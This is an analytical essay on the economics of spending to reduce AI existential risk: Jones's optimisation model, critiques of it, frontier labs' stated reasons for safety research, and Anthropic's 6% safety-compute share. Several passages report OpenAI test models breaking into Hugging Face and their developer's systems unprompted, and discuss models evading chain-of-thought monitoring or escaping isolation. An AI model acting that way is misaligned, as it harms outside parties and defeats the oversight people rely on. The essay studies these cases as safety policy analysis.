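To get from an upper limit to an actual amount, Jones treats the country as one typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and β is a discount for the future. V is now the satisfaction a survivor gets from the rest of life. Spending more reduces consumption today but raises the chance of getting V.

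The best amount is where one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety that the dollar could buy:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

Jones also writes this as a product of three factors:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × (value of remaining life ÷ a year's consumption)

Here η is the elasticity of the risk, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

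For more exact results, the model needs a curve for how the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is the risk that spending can remove, and it shrinks towards zero as total spending, Nx, grows, where N is the number of people paying. Jones sets α through a more intuitive number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year.

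| Assumption | Starting value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

With the starting values, Jones finds that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The other results change one assumption at a time:

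| Change from the starting values | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
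| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective research can lower the best amount to spend. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best amount falls, because less money is enough.

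Sometimes the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety, which in the model is roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is what it would be worth to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones gets W = 0.6 from the starting values, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or did so a fifth as effectively, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. The same goes for a risk of 0.1%.

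Jones then ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but the best amount was still zero in about one run in eight.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The percentages in the results table are too high to be consistent with the paper's own starting point. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' worth of GDP. This programme would remove two-thirds of the removable risk, but removing all of it is worth only 0.6 years' worth of GDP, so the programme costs more than it is worth.

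The reason is that the model's estimate of how far the risk falls is based on ten years of spending, but the cost it compares with the value of a life includes only one year. Correcting this mismatch has the same effect on the optimality condition as making the risk ten times smaller. The 1% case then becomes the 0.1% case, for which Jones found that the country should spend nothing.

A simpler check gives the same answer. Jones explained in slides from August 2025 that, with the starting values, spending a whole year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For the average American, this means giving up $85,000 for a reduction worth $25,000. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than the last, but each still buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety.

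This doesn't defeat the case for spending, because the 1% risk was a cautious assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the costs corrected, a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year for ten years, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Spending starts to be worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Below that, it is worthwhile only if the research works better than Jones assumed.

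In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also conclude from an economic model that a rational person would spend massively on reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop the technology at all. They describe actual spending as close to zero.

### Doubts about the risk and the value of a life

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones's paper as admirably bold but questioned most of its inputs. The slides in Lashkari (2025), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, begin with the Covid comparison. Covid killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and what the money would pay for is less clear. Climate change may be a closer parallel, although its trends are more predictable. Lashkari puts American spending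 on preventing and limiting climate change at about 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP.

Lashkari also doubts the survey, because people are bad at estimating small probabilities and the wording of a question affects their answers. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the danger itself, objecting that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

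If nobody can agree on how large the risk is, one option is to plan for the highest plausible estimate. Lashkari raises this as an alternative to Jones's method, which treats the risk as a known number. It would probably increase spending, since the highest plausible risk is well above 1%. But in the worst case the research might also do nothing, and then this rule would not justify spending on it.

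The value placed on a life is also less certain than it looks. Another economist, Judith Chevalier, used asteroid defence to work out what Americans actually pay to avoid extinction. Chevalier (2025), *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it and reduced the chance of a strike that would wipe out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about 4,000 expected deaths prevented, at up to $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, which allows for people having fewer years left to lose by the time the danger arrives.

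Valuing a life at $0.75 million lowers the 20-year upper limit from 5.9% of GDP to 0.44%, or about $130 billion a year. Chevalier doesn't claim that this is what a life is worth. Voters may simply find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and will probably find the risk from AI even harder. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since a safe superintelligence protects people even in countries that spent nothing. Jones's figures for the United States count only American lives, about one in 24 of the lives at risk.

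### What does a dollar of safety research buy?

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, which is the main weakness of every estimate here. Jones called the rough calculation "incomplete" in slides from July 2025, and ended the talk by asking what evidence there is that such spending works.

Lashkari's slides show how much depends on the answer. For a 1% risk, the optimality condition reduces to

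spending per person ≈ η × $100,000

With η at 0.01, each American should pay about $1,000, though Lashkari questioned this step. The total is $340 billion, or $17 billion a year over 20 years, a hundredth of the upper limit. With η at 0.2, a value typical of the results in Jones's model, the total is 20 times as large. No study shows which of these values a government should use.

The shape of the curve matters as much as its steepness. Under Jones's assumptions, the first $100 billion would prevent about 4,000 expected deaths in the United States, at $25 million each, which is more than American agencies would pay. If instead each doubling of total spending helps equally, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, and takes 0.01 percentage points off the risk, then each doubling prevents 34,000 expected deaths, worth $340 billion. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion would cost far less than that,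 and spending would stay worthwhile up to a total of about $490 billion. Both curves are guesses, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the first dollar is worth spending.

Alignment researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, as Anthropic's automated researchers did, but nobody knows how much less likely that makes a catastrophe. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to compare, and observing one would come too late to be useful. Some other safety measures are easier to test. Engineers can count road deaths before and after a new rule, and NASA hit a harmless asteroid with a spacecraft in 2022 and showed that its path had changed.

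The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that spending can reduce the risk. In *I think we will be ok*, he argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, which he says won't happen because AI is too valuable. This is too pessimistic about research, since people keep finding ways to test and correct models, but nobody can show that these methods will work on a system more capable than its overseers. Lashkari makes the related point that safety spending is hard to separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Most measures that safety researchers propose would also affect development. If a company delays a model by six months to test it, for example, the testers' salaries are a small part of the cost.

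Jones later gave a smaller number in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from February 2026, saying it was easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP, on safety. If this is a yearly amount, the total over ten years is $1 trillion. For a 1% risk, that would be worth paying if doubling the spending from that level would lower the risk from 1% to 0.98%. This standard is much easier to meet than the one behind the 15.8% figure, but it is still an untested assumption about research.

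### A third of the research budget

The best-known demand for a specific amount is that major technology companies and public funders put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, a figure that did not come from a calculation of this kind. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the demand in October 2023, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version that *Science* published in May 2024, repeated it. TIME counted 24 experts behind the first paper, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

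The only reason given directly for the number is the phrase "given the stakes", but the rest of the paper gives better ones. It cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Bengio and colleagues also argued that people have to work on safety problems deliberately, because more computing power won't solve them by itself, as it has many capability problems. They argued too that preparing late is far worse than preparing early. Because few people had worked on many of these problems, they thought more research might make real progress, although they said they didn't know whether technical work could solve them in time.

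These are good reasons to spend much more, but they don't show that the share should be one-third. Someone who accepted all of them could just as well ask for a fifth or a half. The paper calls a third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which is loose if everything else goes to capabilities, because they would get twice as much. The figure is probably best read as a claim that safety should be one of an AI developer's main activities.

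A share of a budget is also a different kind of target from Jones's, because in his formula the right amount depends on the risk and on how well the research works, not on the size of a company's research budget. A fixed share makes more sense if safety research has to keep up with capability research, so that a company that doubles its capability research must also double its safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) builds this into its model by making progress on safety depend on the share of compute that goes to safety research.

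The two approaches happen to give similar amounts. Lashkari put total AI investment at about 1% of American GDP in 2025, so Jones's figure of a third of 1% of GDP was about a third of that investment. But much of the investment pays for data centres, so a third of research budgets alone would be less.

Bengio and colleagues set no deadline for the target and did not say exactly which expenses count toward it, so a company could claim to have adopted it without changing much. Their list of safety problems runs from reducing bias to stopping AI systems from seizing control of their own training, so a company's share would depend heavily on whether it counted routine work such as content filtering.

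Under this demand, companies would also pay for something that mostly benefits other people. If a company's model causes a catastrophe, the company can lose no more than everything it owns, and everyone else bears the rest of the loss. Jones concludes that AI companies don't take the full risk into account when they decide how much to spend, and suggests taxing AI chips to subsidise safety research.

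## What reasons do AI companies give for paying for safety research?

If AI companies don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, as Jones concludes, they will probably spend too little on preventing one. But they do spend something, and they have published their reasons. Anthropic wants to change how its competitors behave. OpenAI expects AI to take over much of AI research soon, and its chief scientist admits that nobody can yet supervise AI doing that work well enough. Google DeepMind wants measures it can put in place at short notice, and Microsoft starts from the principle that people should stay in control. Some of these reasons would be just as good if superintelligence were thirty years away, but others would mostly no longer apply.

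The same documents help the companies recruit staff and win over lawmakers, so they are better evidence of which arguments a company wants to be known for than of how it sets its budget.

### Making competitors copy good practice

Anthropic admits in Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, that it is building what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company's explanation, in which it calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. The bet looks much worse if powerful AI is coming partly because Anthropic is building it.

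In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. The company also thought that AI's largest effects might begin within a decade.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Anthropic hopes to achieve by working at the frontier. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He adds that a careful company can make its own models safer, but most of the risk comes from everyone's models together, so Anthropic also needs to influence its competitors.

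Amodei calls Anthropic's approach the "race to the top", meaning competition that leads AI companies to copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, which other companies can adopt. Responsible practices also attract the best researchers, which puts pressure on rivals to adopt similar practices. Detailed public reports on the risks help outsiders judge what every company is doing.

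Amodei gives hiring as an example. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates say this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs them, and thinks people underestimate them for the same reason.

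This works because researchers are scarce. Losing one good candidate over a missing practice may not matter to a company, but losing five gives it a reason to adopt the practice even if its managers don't believe in it. Amodei gives no numbers and doesn't name the practice in any particular case, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

Other companies can also copy a safety practice more easily when it is cheap. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that much of the work is reducing the cost of safety measures until a company can use them and stay competitive. It thinks a frontier lab is the best place to do this. A university team could invent a filter for weapons questions, for example, but it couldn't easily show that a company can run the filter on millions of conversations without driving customers away. Anthropic hopes that lawmakers, too, will be more willing to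 require a practice they have seen work.

The risk report lists methods that Anthropic developed and describes as widely used. One is Constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges a model's answers against written principles and the training rewards answers that follow them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some support to the claim of wide use. It describes training in which an AI grades a model's actions against a "spec" or "constitution", and calls it a core part of how developers make modern AI assistants. OpenAI might have developed something similar independently, but the approach has clearly spread.

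Anthropic was also the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a developer will have in place as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have frameworks of their own. Anthropic has since weakened its policy by dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. A company can therefore drop the most demanding part of a practice even after others have copied it, and the race to the top probably does least to encourage measures that would make a company lose its lead.

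Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five "pillars" describing the world the company wants to bring about. The first is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. The second is that developers everywhere follow safe practices, with regulation to enforce them. The race to the top could produce the second without any law only if every company thought the same recruits and reputation were worth competing for, which may be why Anthropic also wants laws.

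Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote on the report's web page that building AI safely "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator" but a necessary step towards AI's benefits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also gives the "for-profit value" of safety and interpretability research as one reason to keep it inside the company rather than pay for it through a new charitable fund. Yet Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that "all this safety stuff" made the commercial pressure on Anthropic even harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). Both claims can be true if the research brings in some money but less than it costs.

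### Two races at once

Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. It works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". When Anthropic releases a better model, its competitors have to catch up, and everyone has less time for safety research. Anthropic also says in its risk report that risks are low at present, but that the effects of speeding up AI development are difficult to analyse.

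Mowshowitz (2026) considers this drawback the main problem. He wrote on December 2, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that other companies respond by joining both races. He thinks running both races is a bad deal because Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second place.

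A little arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Say that AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic didn't exist. Let b be the share of that risk that the copied practices remove, and a the proportion by which the extra speed increases it. The risk with Anthropic is then

10% × (1 − b) × (1 + a)

The numbers here are invented, since nobody has measured either effect:

| Anthropic's position | Risk removed by copied practices (b) | Risk added by speed (a) | Resulting risk |
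|---|---|---|---|
| Leads, and its practices work well | 20% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Leads, and its practices achieve little | 5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Comes second, and its practices work fairly well | 15% | 2% | 8.7% |

Leading reduces the risk only if b is greater than a/(1 + a), which is about 9% when the extra speed adds a tenth to the risk. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, so for him b is large. Mowshowitz describes this as the view that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect that to last, so for him b is small. The last row shows that a company could do slightly more good by not leading, if it loses only a little influence by falling behind and avoids most of the acceleration.

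Amodei had answered a similar criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" at the frontier. He also listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support. These included backing SB 53 (a California AI safety law) when regulation was very unpopular, adding strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

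Calvin's own list was about the other race, and included deals for $500 billion of compute, an in-house chip team, heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and noted that they predated the call for pacing. But a frontier company speeds up the field through its ordinary business, so this reply doesn't answer the objection. The sacrifices Amodei lists do show that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first when it is expensive. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly, though he thinks that in several cases the company had little choice.

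Calvin also quoted a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better, and in November wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. There is still disagreement about how much influence a company loses by coming second. The recruiting example suggests the loss might be small, because candidates can name a practice as their reason for choosing a company even if its model isn't the best.

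Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but has a small worry that applicants may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Its competitors would then get a false idea of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good. But the same weakness could just as easily help a bad practice spread if it were fashionable among applicants.

### Supervising AI that builds AI

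In an essay published in September, Pachocki calls alignment the core problem in AI research and argues that what AI is about to do is making it more urgent. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that AI could keep improving at its present speed until it reaches recursive self-improvement, and he is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He writes little about influencing competitors.

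The difficulty he describes is generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. As models become more capable, people give them work that is less and less like their training. A model that learned to be honest in ordinary conversations may not be honest when it spends a week negotiating with other AI systems, and its developers can't easily tell in advance whether it will be.

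OpenAI's models had already shown this in the Hugging Face break-in. The agents kept to one limit by not tricking people into giving them access, but they took other actions that were outside the task and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Pachocki says that grading a model's behaviour during training works well on average but depends on which situations the training includes. The main alternative is to build on good behaviour that the model has picked up from its training texts. That can also fail, because a model pushed hard enough towards difficult goals in later training may learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to reach them.

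Since there is no good theory of generalisation, and probably won't be one soon without help from more powerful AI, researchers have to check what a model does. Pachocki thinks this checking is arguably more important at present than alignment methods. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in words before giving an answer. If training rewards only the result and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.

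This method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to fix some of this by also reading signals from inside the network, but he expects AI progress will increasingly have to wait until people are confident in their monitoring.

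That gives OpenAI a more selfish reason to pay for safety research. If a company won't train a stronger model until it can monitor the one it has, better monitoring gets it to the next model sooner. But this reason only applies to companies that keep to such a rule, since others can go ahead without spending the money. Pachocki wants commitments like OpenAI's to become mandatory across the industry, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them, which would give every developer the same incentive.

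He argues that much smarter models should be trained quickly because people will need them for defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and some agents will pursue their own aims or those of criminals. Defenders therefore need AI that is at least as capable and that they can trust, so the argument for building it also supports aligning it. Anthropic says that defenders have already used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, which is some evidence that this can work.

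The defence argument has a similar problem to the race-to-the-top argument. Each company needs a stronger model partly because other companies are building them, and its own model then adds to what everyone else has to defend against. Pachocki seems aware of this, and warns that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, while finding ways for people to stay involved. The company passes up gains in mathematics it thinks it could make because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Pachocki doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for the research community to do, but OpenAI pursues self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier.

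This makes it hard to say which part of the effort is for safety. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an AI that does alignment research and an AI that improves itself look like very similar inventions. Mowshowitz would prefer AI to be better at mathematics or medical research and worse at building its successors, but thinks that competition pushes companies to do the opposite.

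### What OpenAI says about present dangers

OpenAI also gives reasons that don't depend on self-improvement. Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. In that incident, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

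A company has a much stronger interest in preventing this kind of harm than in preventing extinction. If a model damages its developer's systems or breaks into a business partner's, the developer suffers much of the harm within weeks, through repairs, lost time and angry customers. Jones's point about companies ignoring most of the risk therefore matters less here than for the worst harms.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company handles such dangers at different stages. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse before outside customers get access. Much of this is the routine cost of running AI systems safely. Research is needed where existing methods fail, such as when a model escapes from an isolated test or learns to hide its reasoning.

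OpenAI also differs from Anthropic on how good practices should spread. In an earlier set of policy recommendations, OpenAI proposed that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and share their safety research, what they learn about new risks, and ways to make the race between them less intense. It compared this to the development of building codes and fire standards. Builders don't install fire escapes to attract better architects than their competitors, and Amodei's mechanism would probably be too weak to make them do so on its own. But a company can publish a method without waiting for an agreement, which takes time to negotiate.

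Most recently, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They don't treat safety research as enough by itself, since even systems that behaved well would need a limit on their capability.

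### Ready at any moment

Google DeepMind's case predates the incidents of 2026 and is the most explicit about timelines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) set out how the company planned to prevent AGI from causing severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole. AGI here means a system that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper leaves new risks from superintelligence for later.

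Shah and colleagues start from what they call an "evidence dilemma". With most products, a developer can watch for accidents and then fix the cause. These harms are too large for that approach, so researchers have to prepare before there is clear evidence that an AI system could cause them. This is another form of the long-lead-time argument, and it applies whatever the timeline. But to avoid wasting work on dangers that may never come, they focus on abilities that AI could acquire in ways they can already foresee.

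They say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach that the company can put into effect quickly whenever it becomes necessary. The term comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one if it runs longer.

In practice, this means preferring measures that fit into the way companies already train AI. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether those would be ready in time. Suppose, for example, that a rough method available now would remove half of the risk, and a better one would remove all of it but take 15 years to develop. If there is a 30% chance that AGI will take longer than 15 years, the better method removes 30% of the risk on average,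 and the rough one removes 50%. The better method removes more risk on average only if that chance is above 50%. A company with enough money should work on both.

The "anytime" argument depends on a fair chance that AGI will arrive soon, though it doesn't assume that it will. Someone who was sure that AGI was 30 years away would have little use for measures that engineers could switch on next month, and would invest more in the method with guarantees.

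Shah and colleagues also consider the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which would leave people very little time to notice new problems and respond, so AI might have to do some of the safety work. They think this is manageable because they expect progress to be roughly continuous, with no sudden large jump in ability from a small increase in compute or research effort. That would let them test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few.

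This assumption links AI ability only to the amount of compute and research that goes in, so it doesn't imply that progress will be slow. If AI researchers make that amount grow ten times as fast, several generations of AI systems could go by in the time that one takes now, and each round of testing would have to be much quicker.

The plan has two defences against misaligned models. The company tries to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals, and it limits and monitors what the model can do in case that training fails. The second defence suits an uncertain timeline particularly well, because it can be useful even if nobody has solved alignment by the time AGI arrives.

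### Control as a principle

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control as companies develop superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft intends it to guide how it develops its models from 2027. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describing it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

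Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct bans certain actions outright, and the company asked the public to comment on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

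Microsoft's reason is about who should be in charge, so it doesn't depend on the timeline. People who want to be able to switch off an AI system in 2027 will presumably want the same in 2057. But writing the rule down is easier than getting a model to follow it. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems despite having learned values that should have kept them out. A code like Microsoft's therefore creates work for alignment researchers, who have to find out how to train a model that accepts a shutdown even in situations nobody thought of, and how to check that it will.

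### Which reasons depend on a short timeline

The table sorts the companies' main reasons by what would happen to them if everyone learned that superintelligence was at least thirty years away.

| Reason for paying | Company | If superintelligence is 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Models already cause damage | OpenAI | Just as good |
| Preparation must start before the danger is clear | Google DeepMind | Still good, but less urgent |
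| People should stay in control of AI | Microsoft, OpenAI | Just as good |
| Recruits and customers prefer a careful company | Anthropic | Just as good |
| A careful leader raises standards everywhere | Anthropic | Good for as long as the company leads |
| Measures must be ready at any moment | Google DeepMind | Much weaker |
| Defenders need trustworthy AI of their own | OpenAI | Weaker, though hackers already use AI |
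| Today's models are realistic enough to study | Anthropic | Weaker, because later systems may be different |
| AI is starting to build its successors | OpenAI, Anthropic | Mostly gone |

Anthropic's original strategy, the race to the top, makes more sense on a long timeline than on the short one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now expects. Practices need time to spread from one company to the next, so the benefits should be larger if superintelligence is further away. Speeding up the field does the most harm when little time is left, because losing six months out of two years matters more than losing six months out of thirty years. Amodei says that the theory hasn't changed, but that faster progress makes its trade-offs more acute and that the company now has to slow down enough to steer safely.

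Anthropic has a partial answer to the worry that later systems will differ from today's. It deliberately trains models with a flaw that might otherwise appear only much later, such as a hidden goal, and studies how to find it. The results are still about today's kind of neural network, but researchers don't have to wait for the flaw to arise on its own.

The main reason in the 2026 documents is that AI could build its own successors. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers treated this as one assumption among several and called it only plausible. A year and a half later, it is central to both Pachocki's essay and Amodei's, and Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pachocki thinks OpenAI should focus mostly on the next few years. The second most important reason is the damage that models have already done. It gives the companies a concrete example, and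 it is the reason that should persuade people who don't believe the forecasts.

AI companies say surprisingly little about customer trust, even though it is a reason that would appeal to any business. Amodei mentions customers in one sentence about the race to the top, and his sister denies that safety is mainly a way to stand out. Companies may think the argument sounds too self-interested in a document about catastrophe, or they may find that customers mostly choose a model for its abilities and price.

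A company's reasons also affect what it pays for. One that expects AI to build its successors within a few years will fund automated alignment research and monitoring, as OpenAI does, and spend less on slower projects. If the forecasts are wrong, that slower work won't have been done when people need it. Anthropic, at least, still does such work. It wrote in its February risk report that much of its technical safety research aims at better scientific understanding and at longer-term risks, and that it publishes most of this research.

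## How much is actually spent, and by whom?

In 2023, outsiders such as Aschenbrenner could only guess how many people at each AI lab worked on alignment. Anthropic has since published its own measurement, which found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research.

Anthropic released the figure on September 17, five days after Amodei called for pacing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's AI research is now done by AI, and how well people can oversee its agents. Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can check chip logs more easily than a company's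 statement that safety is a priority.

### What the 6% covers

The 6% is a share of research compute only, which excludes the chips that answer customers' questions. Anthropic also left out its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic considers the figure conservative, partly because it did not count safety work that also improves capability.

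The choice of total makes a big difference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish where all their compute goes. They illustrate this with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
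| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety research, this company could truthfully report that safety gets 4% of its compute, 6% of its research compute, or 8% of its compute if it counts safeguards.

The figures also depend on how research is classified. Dean and Larsen would count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, which is close to Anthropic's rule. This makes it harder for a company to pass off product work as safety research, but it also leaves out some real safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and easier to sell, and the whole experiment would count as capability research. Anthropic's true share is therefore probably higher than 6%.

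Compute is also only part of what research costs. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model does, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort that goes into it. The safety share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research that AI systems did.

This makes it hard to compare the 6% with Bengio and colleagues' demand for a third of research budgets, which also include salaries. Suppose a company spends 80% of its research budget on compute and 20% on staff, and that 6% of the compute and a quarter of the staff go to safety. Safety then gets 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9.8%, of the budget. In this example, the share would reach only about 25% even if every researcher worked on safety. When compute takes up most of the budget, a company can't reach a third without giving safety researchers far more compute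 or finding other things for them to spend money on.

A single week is also a short sample, because a large training run can occupy a big part of a company's chips for a while and then end. Suppose safety research uses 6 of the 100 units of compute in use, and a training run uses 50. When the run ends and its chips stand idle, the safety share doubles to 12%, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

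Converting the 6% into dollars would also require knowing how much Anthropic spends on research compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's spending on all compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It was $433 million in all of 2023.

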